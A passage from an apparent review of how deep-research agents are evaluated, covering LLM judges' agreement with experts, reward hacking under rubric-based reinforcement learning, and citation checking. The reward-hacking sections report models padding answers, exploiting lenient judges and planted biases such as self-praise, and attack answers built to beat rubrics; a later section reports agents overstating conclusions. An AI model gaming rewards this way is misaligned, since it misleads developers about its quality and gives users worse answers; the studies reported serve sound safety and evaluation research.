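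Other LLM judges chose the benchmark's intended winners using the rubrics of the original benchmarks. Three annotators who had or were working towards a PhD then also ranked the reports. They initially agreed 63% of the time, and the team dropped cases where they still disagreed after discussion. A high score therefore shows that a judge agrees with a rubric and the model that applied it, on cases where the annotators could reach agreement.

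Liu and colleagues read 52 wrong verdicts by three judges on 20 hard cases. In 63.5% of the verdicts, the judge had based its choice on qualities outside the rubric. In one case, the question was whether small language models gain more from reinforcement learning or from distillation, which means training them on the outputs of a larger model. The heaviest of the rubric's nine items, worth 3 of 18 points, was an explanation of why distillation works better. One report included this explanation and scored 10/18, while the other left it out and scored 6/18. All three judges preferred the lower-scoring report. Their reasons included its recent sources and concrete test results.

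These judges apparently had no access to the rubric, so they did not disregard an instruction. They had to guess what mattered, and they did not obviously guess wrong, because a specialist could reasonably prefer either report. The losing report cited 32 different sources and presented experimental evidence, while the winner had 21 citations and repeatedly cited one older model and a blog.

Some of the judges' other errors are clear. Two judges dismissed the true box-office record of the film *Nezha 2* as a fabrication after misreading the Chinese unit for 100 million as a billion. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred a report for its specific figures, even though it noted that the citations might not be real.

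Agreement with people doesn't show that a judge is right either, because it depends on which people are doing the rating. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. The same judge had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts, depending on the quality being rated, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since each one's ratings had a correlation of over 0.6 with the average of the others. But raters can agree with one another and still measure the wrong thing. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system that had summarised it, so they were useless for comparing systems.

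Using experts instead of crowdworkers probably helps, but Hwang's experts also had different priorities. One expert's preferences mostly followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to citation support. Anyone writing a rubric has to choose between such priorities, and no agreement figure can show that the choice is right for a particular reader.

### As good as another expert

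Defenders of LLM judges answer that a judge shouldn't have to agree with people more than people agree with each other. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls human agreement "the practical ceiling" for an automated grader on subjective rubrics. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, which the paper takes as support for using it as a judge. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) defends its judges in the same way, reporting kappas of 0.77 to 0.84, which are within the range it found between human annotators.

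This is a reasonable argument. If a judge differs from one expert no more than a second expert does, anyone who would accept the second expert's opinion needs some reason to reject the judge's. Judges are also improving. In *InsightPro*, their correlation with experts rose from 0.43 for a small model to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra.

But the usual comparison gives the judge an advantage. Benchmarks often compare the judge with the average or majority of several experts, but compare the experts with each other one at a time. Suppose each of three experts picks the better report 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Any two experts agree on 68% of pairs of reports (0.8² + 0.2²), and the majority is right on about 90%. A judge that is also right 80% of the time agrees with the majority on about 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so it appears to beat the experts even though it is only as accurate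 as each of them. The judge's lead of about three points on *DeepResearch Bench* is small enough to have arisen this way.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage by comparing each person with the rest of the panel too. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two graders. On a code readability benchmark, the best judge scored 0.28, while the people scored 0.23 with each other. Under the fairer comparison, the people scored 0.40. The published judges fell below the fairer human score on all three benchmarks in the study, though the gap for readability was not statistically significant. The tasks come from software engineering, but the arithmetic is the same for research reports.

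The standard also becomes too easy to meet when people barely agree with each other. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two human readers had a kappa of only 0.17, and every model agreed with the expert reader at least that well. This shows only that the labels were unreliable. The paper sensibly recommends measuring human agreement first and redesigning the labels if it is too low.

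A judge that makes as many mistakes as an expert can do more damage because it repeats them in every report it grades. Adding more judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts agreed with each other 86% of the time on the overall usefulness of literature reviews, so their judgments were not just a matter of taste. Two judge models agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality, including those on which they matched the experts poorly. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, two frontier models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60, more than three times the human figure. Agreement between models is easy to measure, but it should not count as evidence that they are right.

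Small tests can't rule out such blind spots. Artiles and colleagues had 50 people with postgraduate training compare pairs of reports written by automated researchers, with five people judging each pair. The judge matched the majority on eight of ten pairs, but random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

Judges also tend to be lenient. In Hwang and colleagues' citation test, 85% of the disagreements about full support were cases where the judge accepted a claim that the researcher did not. This leniency can distort rankings because some reports benefit more than others. Chen and colleagues describe a chemistry question about simulating an electric field when a molecule's orientation is uncertain. One long, well-organised report covered the general topic but spent only a few sentences on the actual problem. The judge gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was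 5.87. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, people rated work done with GPT models 0.12 points above work done with Claude models on average. The judge scored both higher than people did, but it raised GPT's scores more, which widened the gap to 0.29.

Hwang and colleagues also worry that judges apply the standards of a general researcher and miss what a specialist would see. They base this mainly on a drop in agreement from 65.0% (39 of 60 pairs) on questions near the annotator's field to 57.3% (43 of 75) on the annotator's own questions. A difference this size could easily be due to chance, and the two protocols used different questions. However, the second protocol also replaced Elicit with another agent, which should have made agreement easier, and agreement still fell.

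A follow-up test provides better evidence. Annotators reviewed 151 passages on which they and the judge had disagreed about relevance, with the judge's reasons shown where available. Annotators with expertise near the topic switched to the judge's verdict more often, while those who had written the question more often called the difference subjective. This suggests people with less knowledge are easier to persuade, which makes their agreement a weaker test. But both groups insisted on their own verdict only 15–17% of the time, so even the specialists seldom thought the judge was plainly wrong.

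Matching another expert can therefore justify using a judge to check reports for stated facts or to separate strong agents from weak ones, but not to choose between two similar agents or to decide whether a particular report is sound. In *InsightPro*, soundness was the one quality on which GPT-6 Astra did not match the experts.

### A study that would settle it

A decisive study would test the four claims separately on the same reports. Specialists would write questions from their current research, and some of the agents would be close in quality. At least five specialists in the same narrow field would read each set of reports without knowing which agents wrote them. They would rank the reports, apply the rubric's criteria and name the most serious faults. The researchers could then compare both the judge and the fifth specialist with the majority of the other four. Readers from neighboring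 fields would grade the same reports, which would show whether the judge's grades are closer to theirs or to the specialists'.

To test whether the score measures what matters, the specialists would name these faults before they saw the rubric. The researchers could then count how many the rubric covers, much as Lee and colleagues checked how well their rubrics had anticipated scientists' criticisms. A separate team would compare the claims with the sources and the agents' logs, so that part of the test would not depend on anyone's preference. The team would also plant known faults in some reports, such as an invented source or a long, polished answer to a slightly different question. If specialists caught the planted faults and the judge did not, high agreement on ordinary reports would be weak evidence that the judge is right.

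The study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Reliably detecting a difference like that between 65.0% and 57.3% takes about 620 pairs in each group, if the groups read different reports. Hwang's annotators needed 90 minutes to rank and rate three reports, which yield three pairs. Five specialists judging 620 pairs each would therefore need about 1,550 hours in total, not counting the other readers and the checks on claims. That is only a little more than half the labour that went into *ResearchRubrics*.

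## What happens when agents are trained on rubric scores

A rubric that grades finished agents fairly may no longer do so once a developer uses its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Supporters of rubric rewards argue that a good rubric describes a good report, so a model that learns to satisfy it should write better reports, much as students learn a subject by preparing for a well-made exam. Critics reply that a rubric describes only part of what makes a report good, and that training teaches the model whatever raises the score most easily.

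An agent's score can rise during training without its work improving, for two reasons. The judge may misapply a criterion. For example, if the rubric requires a report on speed cameras to state "the number of deaths and the years covered", the judge may give credit to a report that states only the number. A stronger judge would catch this error. The judge may also apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something important, such as a penalty for putting ten pages of background before the answer. A stronger judge would not fix this, because the rubric would still be incomplete.

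### Credit for criteria that the answer does not meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. The model wrote answers of at most 2,000 tokens and could not search the web, so it was not a research agent. Some training runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on the training, then graded the same answers on the same criteria.

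Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

exploitation rate = Σ *wNJ* / Σ *wN*.

The sums run over all criteria for 300 test questions. Here *w* is the criterion's weight, *N* is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel rejects four, the rate is 40%.

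| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than an agreement rate of 83% suggests. Before training, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria. By the end of training, almost two-thirds of its new credits were wrong. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so the problem was not limited to the smallest model.

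A rising exploitation rate does not by itself show that gaming increased. Suppose the judge wrongly gives credit four times in every interval, while correct credits fall from six to two because the model has less left to learn. The rate rises from 40% to 67% with no extra gaming. Other measurements do support the team's reading, however. In medicine, the weak judge's score kept rising to the end, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, an outside test with criteria written by physicians, the model rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. When trained with the strong judge, it finished at 31.6%. Much of the training with the weak judge was therefore wasted, though by these measures the model still ended up better than it started.

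The panel can be wrong too. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, the panel models had macro F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.80, so it matched the experts about as well as they did. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel models reject it. However, each panel model agreed with the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria, so they probably share many mistakes, and some of the strong judge's credits that they rejected may have been right.

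GPT-5.4 wrote an explanation for each of 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted them into three types. The examples here are invented:

| Type | Share | Criterion | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion counts as the whole | 36.0% | Gives the fall in deaths and the years it covers | "Deaths fell by 20%." |
| Something implied counts as stated | 34.6% | States that evidence for the rest of the road is thin | "Most evaluations measured deaths near the cameras." |
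| A related point counts as the required one | 29.4% | States that deaths fell near the cameras | "Drivers slowed down near the cameras." |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. The grading instructions already required both judges to withhold credit unless an answer met every part of a criterion, so another reminder would probably not help much. Splitting compound criteria, as *DeepResearch Bench II* does, should remove much of the first type of mistake.

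### Higher scores, worse answers

To look for omissions in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained under the strong judge on 500 medical questions. When the three panel models graded with the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. When the same three models graded without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

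| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, probably because 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of content criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Longer answers made more claims and therefore more false ones. Meeting more content criteria was not associated with a higher proportion of false claims, so the model seems to have padded its answers rather than become more careless with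 each sentence.

However, the instructions for the graders without the rubric steered them towards the original model. The graders had to rate conciseness and place a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which is a sensible standard for medical advice. The preference for the original model was also much weaker on HealthBench questions, where it won 57% of comparisons, excluding ties.

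*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal with Qwen3-4B, another small model. Training raised its score from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of rubric it had trained on, but lowered its score from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had written to judge whether an answer makes the right decision for the patient. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

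The paper attributes the fall in the physicians' score to the way a program adds up the points, because a model can make up for missing the one important decision by meeting easy criteria. The team tested this before any training by editing 300 answers. Naming one more concrete item, without discussing it, raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% did not restore the physicians' score, so length alone does not explain the fall.

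The harm also depends on the subject and the grader. Two language models, grading without a rubric, compared answers from before and after training. In medicine, they preferred the original model's answers on 66% and 94% of pairs. In creative writing, both almost always preferred the trained model's. In science, one preferred the original's on 1% of pairs and the other on 90%. Because graders can disagree this much, one model's preference is not enough to show that rubric training helped or hurt.

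### A bias planted on purpose

A natural judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known bias at a time. They describe a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls. All these studies train with a method called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. A judge that is equally lenient to every answer therefore does no harm here, because the equal bonus cancels out. The dangerous biases favour something the model can choose to do, such as praising its own answer.

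Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed a chosen feature: particular words, a particular format, a blessing, or self-praise. The bonus was large, since they count any answer with an ordinary score above 0.5 as a success. They tested each bonus in instruction-following and in health advice, and the model exploited it in six of the eight settings. They suggest that in the other two, the model may have used the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

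The model learned to exploit a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. In instruction-following, it was exploiting the bonus for particular words by step 116, but the bonus for self-praise only by step 478. By this logic, a research agent would first exploit a judge's bias toward features common in good research, such as length or technical vocabulary, and this kind of gaming is also the hardest to recognise.

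In health advice, ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The ordinary score came from another language model, which has its own biases, so it is an imperfect measure of quality. The experiment shows how training on a score with a known bias can make a model worse, but it does not measure how biased ordinary judges are.

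### Rubrics that reward an unsupported answer

A rubric can also require something false. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 169 tasks that ask for a conclusion the supplied documents cannot support. One task asks for a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no prevention trials and give no such figure. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet awarded full marks on prevention for "0.0%", as if an absence of trials meant an absence of effect. An answer with that figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained why nobody could derive the probability scored 36.

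For each task, a language model writes a rubric from the question and documents. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an attacking answer, meant to score as high as possible, and Claude Haiku 4.5 grades it alongside an honest answer. Opus 5 then checks the attacking answer against a certificate, which lists what the documents do and do not support. A rubric counts as exploited if the attacking answer scores at least as well as the honest one and violates the certificate.

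On 150 tasks, the attack exploited 8% of the rubrics written by Opus 5 and 26% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini, with the other models in between. On 45 hard tasks, which the team had selected because earlier rubrics failed on them, it exploited 36–98%. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced exploitation on the hard tasks from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5.

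On the 45 hard tasks, agents never exploited rubrics based on the certificates. The final check used the same certificates, which weakens this result. Still, it suggests that a rubric is much harder to exploit when its author has already worked out what the evidence supports, which is the difficult part of most open research questions.

The percentages also depend heavily on the model that does the final check. Qin and colleagues checked the same set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores with three models. The exploitation rate was 33.3% with Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol and 66.7% with Gemini-3.8-flash. The main results used Opus 5, so they may be too low, but the team did not establish which checker was right. They also did not train a model in this study. Their attacker could read the rubric, whereas a model in training has to find the rubric's weaknesses by trial and error.

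### Stronger judges and earlier stopping

There is good but limited evidence that stronger judges help. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the strong judge kept the exploitation rate low and preserved nearly all of the gains on HealthBench. It also reduced the fall in overall quality, as graded by GPT-5.4 without the rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Quality still fell, as one would expect if the rubric was incomplete. Cost is another obstacle, because a judge has to grade every attempt. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so the team used it only for periodic checks.

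These periodic checks show when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* reports a run on science questions in which the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. The training judge's scores did not show this decline.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure the gap between the probability it assigns to those answers with the rubric and without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns to do without the rubric what it can already do with it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. However, the signal cannot detect faults that the rubric omits, because it uses answers written to the rubric as the target.

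### Penalties and grouped criteria

If rubrics reward too much content and penalise too few faults, the obvious remedy is to add more penalties. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing this but did not do so. The balance matters for research agents because only about a tenth of the criteria in *DRACO* describe faults, though some of these carry heavy penalties. Penalties are also hard to write, since an author can list the facts a report needs far more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

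*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a related remedy in which a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A group earns points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. In the speed-camera example, a report that gave the fall in deaths without the years would earn nothing for that group, no matter how many other facts it included.

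This raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8 without reducing coverage, but the untrained model had scored 54.1, so the new method recovered only 38% of the loss. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them or adding failure clauses recovered about a third, so the penalties seem to have added little. Having the judge give one score for the whole list recovered nearly 40% and is much simpler than the new method.

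Imitation did better still on this measure. A model trained on sample answers, without reinforcement learning, scored above the untrained model on the physicians' criteria and matched the model trained with the grouped rubric on HealthBench (35.1 against 34.7). It lost 5.7 points on a test of medical knowledge, but developers should still try this simpler method before assuming they need a safer reward.

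### Rubrics that change during training

A model can more easily learn to exploit a criterion that earns points at every step. *Rubric Dropout* therefore removes a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step. On the science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. The score still declined during training, but by less. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak of 67.5% would have worked better, provided that the developer could run the checks needed to find the peak.

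*DR Tulu* uses new criteria instead. It is the only study here that trained a browsing agent to write long reports for rubric rewards. Before training, a language model searches the web and writes a permanent rubric for each question. During training, the agent writes several reports on the question, and a model compares them. The model adds positive criteria for strengths the rubric missed and negative ones for faults such as copying sources word for word. The system keeps the new criteria that best separate the reports and drops those on which all reports score the same.

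Under this last rule, the system drops any criterion against a fault that every report shares, because the criterion does not separate the reports. Keeping it would not help correct the fault, because GRPO learns only from differences between reports.

After training on sample runs, an agent averaged 53.9 on four benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on rubric scores raised the average to 65.6, with gains on all four benchmarks, even though their rubrics and judges differed from those used in training. The changing criteria account for only a small part of this gain, since removing them lowered the average by at most two points. Using a weaker model to write and apply the rubrics lowered the average only slightly. After 1,000 steps, it was 58.3 with Qwen3-8B and 59.6 with GPT models.

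The source of the initial criteria also mattered. In a shorter experiment, training on rubrics written without a web search raised the agent's score on ScholarQA-CS2 from 73.4 to 83.2 but lowered its scores on the other three benchmarks by about two or three points each. Rubrics based on a search avoided most of these losses. The training questions in this experiment were all about scientific literature, which may partly explain the uneven results.

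There is little direct evidence that changing the criteria prevents gaming. In a test with a single question, the model had started to answer a request for a literature survey with Python code, and new negative criteria made this less common. The main results all come from benchmarks that a judge scores with a rubric or similar criteria, so they could miss the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The paper acknowledges that the runs with the highest training reward did not always do best on the benchmarks, and that the agent may have learned the training judge's preferences.

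### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find a rubric's weaknesses before a model in training does. One language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a second confirms that the answer has a serious fault, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three in a row bring no change.

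The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. In the one example the paper gives, they stayed short, with four or five criteria each. Training three small chat models with the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. The margins over the best competitor were often small, ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 points for Qwen3-4B.

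This is good evidence that attacks improve rubrics, but only indirect evidence that they prevent reward hacking. The study does not report whether the training score and an independent score diverged during training, which is how the other studies detected hacking. A research rubric with 26 or 71 criteria also leaves much more to attack, and confirming a fault in a long report may require reading its sources. If the model that confirms faults makes a mistake, the loop will write that mistake into the rubric.

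### A test on deep-research agents

The problems seen in small chat models could be milder or worse in deep-research agents. An agent that can search can look up a fact that a criterion requires, so it may be less likely to bluff. But its reports are much longer, which leaves more room for padding and makes it harder for a judge to notice that a required point is missing.

Settling the question would take training runs from the same starting agent. They would pair both a weak and a strong judge with fixed rubrics, grouped rubrics with penalties, changing rubrics, and rubrics repaired by attacking them. Each combination needs several runs to measure how much luck affects training, which Mahmoud and colleagues could not do with only one run per setting. A few runs should also limit report length to show how much of any decline is due to padding.

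Training agents on rubric scores used to be very expensive. The final *DR Tulu* run alone took 27,000 GPU-hours and relied on live web searches. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, trains agents on a stored collection of pages instead of the live web. This cut the cost of searching by a factor of 260 and the waiting time per attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8. The agents did at least as well on the live web afterwards. Stored pages would also let a checker see exactly what the agent saw.

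The researchers would save reports throughout each run and test them in three ways. A panel of stronger judges would regrade them with the same rubric. Specialists would compare early and late reports without seeing the rubric or knowing which was which. Other staff would check a sample of claims against the stored pages and the agents' logs. If the training score rose while the panel's score fell, the training judge would be the likely problem. If the panel's score rose too but the specialists came to prefer the earlier reports, the rubric would be missing something that matters. If the specialists kept preferring the later reports and the sampled claims were supported, the rubric would still be a good measure of quality after training.

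About 200 pairs of reports would be enough to detect a 60–40 preference reliably. At the 52 minutes per pair estimated earlier, each comparison would take roughly 170 hours of reading, so the researchers could have specialists judge a few important checkpoints but not every one.

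## Do the citations exist and support the claims?

Citations should let a reader check a report without repeating the research. In a report on speed cameras, they could go wrong in four ways:

| Fault | Example | LLM judge with a rubric | Expert reader | Process check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The county evaluation does not exist | Usually misses it | Catches it by looking it up | Catches it, because no such page is in the log |
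| Unsupported claim | The evaluation is real but measured speeds, not deaths | Usually misses it | Catches it by opening the source | Catches it if the log contains the page's text |
| Missing citation | "Deaths fell by 20%", with no source | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Omitted evidence | The report leaves out a study that found no fall in deaths | Catches it if a criterion asks for it | Catches it if they know the literature | Catches it if the agent saw the study |

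The table assumes that the LLM judge reads only the report. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang and colleagues have the judge score each criterion on its text alone, so a correct fact earns its points whether the cited source is real or invented. *CompareDR* lets its judge request one outside check per criterion, but only if the result could change the score. The judge must not lower a score merely because nobody has verified a claim online.

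A process check can use the pages the agent retrieved. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) recommend auditing the agent's planning, searching and summarizing as well as its report, because errors build up along the way. Tracing numbers from the agent's own experiments, the subject of *Beyond fabrication*, also requires the agent's files.

### Precision and recall

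A grader who wants to check citations systematically can do so in five steps:

1. Split the report into claims that each state one fact. "Deaths fell by 20% near the cameras and by 2% elsewhere" becomes two claims.
2. Match each claim with its citations.
3. Fetch every cited source.
4. Have a language model decide whether the source's text supports the claim.
5. Calculate **citation precision** (the share of citations that hold up) and **citation recall** (the share of claims needing a source that have full support).

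Suppose the speed-camera report makes ten factual claims and cites a source for only three of them. All three sources support their claims, so precision is 3/3 but recall is only 3/10. The agent then adds one citation to each of the other seven claims, and four of these citations support their claims. Precision falls and recall rises, both to 7/10. Most readers would find the second version more useful, even though it has three misleading citations. A grader needs both numbers because an agent can get perfect precision by citing only its safest claims.

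The third step is harder than it seems because a working link proves very little. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) therefore tests three things separately: whether the link opens, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the claim. A program can do the first test without a language model. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer et al., 2026) uses a test report filled with deliberate errors, in which 98.4% of the links worked but only 18.4% of the citations supported their claims.

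Real agents do better than that, but not well. *DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search engines and deep-research agents, found that citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. More searching does not necessarily help. Leung and colleagues report that the tests in *Cited but Not Verified* covered 14 models, and that the accuracy of factual support fell by about 42% as the number of tool calls rose from 2 to 150.

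### Tracing claims back to their sources

*DeepResearch Bench* has a citation check called FACT, which is separate from its RACE score. As the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes it, FACT extracts statements paired with the web addresses they cite, removes duplicate statements that cite the same address, and checks whether the page supports each remaining statement. Du and colleagues use it to measure citation accuracy, a form of precision, and effective citation count, the number of citations that support their statements.

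Effective citation count and citation accuracy can favour different agents. If 60 of one agent's 100 citations hold up, and 27 of another's 30, the first has the higher effective count and the second has the higher accuracy (90% against 60%). Removing duplicates stops an agent from raising its count by repeating one easy claim, but it could still add correct citations for unnecessary facts. Neither measure covers recall, because both leave out statements without a cited address.

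Uncited statements are common even in careful writing, since authors often cite a source once and then rely on it for several sentences. *DEER* accounts for this by sorting claims into six types and checking three of them: claims with their own citation, and two types of uncited claim whose support is elsewhere in the report. The other three types are structural statements, claims that nobody could verify, and claims with no identifiable support.

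To find the sources for a sentence *s*ᵢ, a language model identifies the set *R*(*s*ᵢ) of earlier sentences that it depends on. If *C*(*s*) is the set of sources cited in a sentence *s*, the checker uses

*V*(*s*ᵢ) = *C*(*s*ᵢ) ∪ ⋃ *C*(*s*ₖ), for every *k* in *R*(*s*ᵢ).

A sentence inherits the citations of the sentences it builds on. Suppose a report states that a county installed cameras in 2015, citing source A, and that yearly deaths near them then fell from 50 to 40, citing source B. The next sentence, "Deaths fell by 20% after the cameras arrived", has no citation, so the checker compares it with A and B and finds it correct. If the sentence were "The cameras prevented 20% of deaths", a strict checker should reject it, because neither source shows that the cameras caused the fall. A checker that looked only at sentences with their own citations would miss this mistake.

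This method depends on the model choosing the right earlier sentences. It also leaves out claims with no identifiable support, so a grader has to count those separately. Otherwise an agent could avoid the check by leaving its weakest claims uncited. *DEER* reports evidence coverage as well as citation support. Its whole evaluation, including the rubric, costs about $0.50 to $1.00 per report.

In *Thomson* (2026), which describes the continual training of large language models, the judge accepts an uncited claim if it follows from claims that have already passed. This avoids requiring the same citation repeatedly, but a mistake in the first check carries over to every later claim that relies on it.

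### How often the checkers are wrong

Leung and colleagues tested eight language models as citation checkers. They built a single long report on 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping, and altered about 60% of its cited claims. For example, the report describes a Taylor series as a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. For each of the benchmark's 624 claim-citation pairs, the checker decides whether the source is relevant and whether it supports the claim. Six language models drafted the answer key, and a person reviewed all of it and settled the 378 decisions on which the models disagreed.

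All eight checkers were too strict about relevance. The correct answer was "relevant" for 79.3% of pairs, but the checkers gave that answer for only 42.9% to 72.0%. Part of the problem was the wording of the instructions, which covered both whether a page was on topic and whether it provided supporting information. For example, a textbook that contradicts a claim about Taylor series is on topic but doesn't support the claim.

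On factual support, the checkers wrongly rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that their sources supported. They caught about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the crude ones, such as reversing a statement's meaning. Leung and colleagues conclude that the main error is rejecting good citations. This fits most of the checkers, but the published scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected about 21 claims and wrongly accepted about 71. The test contained far more unsupported claims than supported ones, so even a modest rate of false acceptance produced many errors.

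The choice of checker can therefore change an agent's score a great deal. Suppose that 80% of the citations in a report support their claims, and that the checkers make errors at the same rates as in the test:

| Checker | Supported claims it rejects | Unsupported claims it accepts | Citation accuracy it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18% | 14% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47% | 2% | 43% |

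Both figures are too low, and they differ by 25 points for the same report. A published citation accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the checker and its error rates are also reported. In training, an overly strict checker could also teach an agent to cite less or hedge more, while an agent can exploit a lenient one.

By contrast, the judge that Hwang and colleagues tested on ScholarQA-CS2 was mostly too lenient. The two studies used different checkers, instructions and reports. It is safer to measure the direction of a checker's errors on a sample of the reports it will grade than to assume that checkers are generally strict or lenient.

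The ranking of the checkers is less certain than their error rates. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on factual support and GPT-5-mini on relevance, but they were the only two of the eight checkers that had helped draft the correct answers. On the decisions a person had to settle, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini overtook Opus on factual support. The differences on factual support were within the margin of error. Price was a poor guide to accuracy, even though the most expensive checker cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

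### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

Every citation in a report can pass a support check while the report's conclusion is still too strong. Suppose a report on speed cameras cites one evaluation that found a 20% fall in deaths and, in another paragraph, a second evaluation that found no change. If the report concludes that "speed cameras reduce deaths" and cites the first evaluation, a checker that reads only that source will accept the claim.

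*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this smoothing. It measures smoothing by extracting a report's main conclusions and collecting evidence from every document the report cites. One language model looks for evidence that supports each conclusion, and another for evidence that contradicts or limits it. A program groups the evidence by topic, and a judge scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). Smoothing counts as material at a score of 3 or more and severe at 4 or more.

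These are the results on ResearcherBench, the largest of the four sets of questions, with 63 to 65 reports per agent:

| Agent | Conclusions with material smoothing | Conclusions with severe smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 60% | 6% |
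| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
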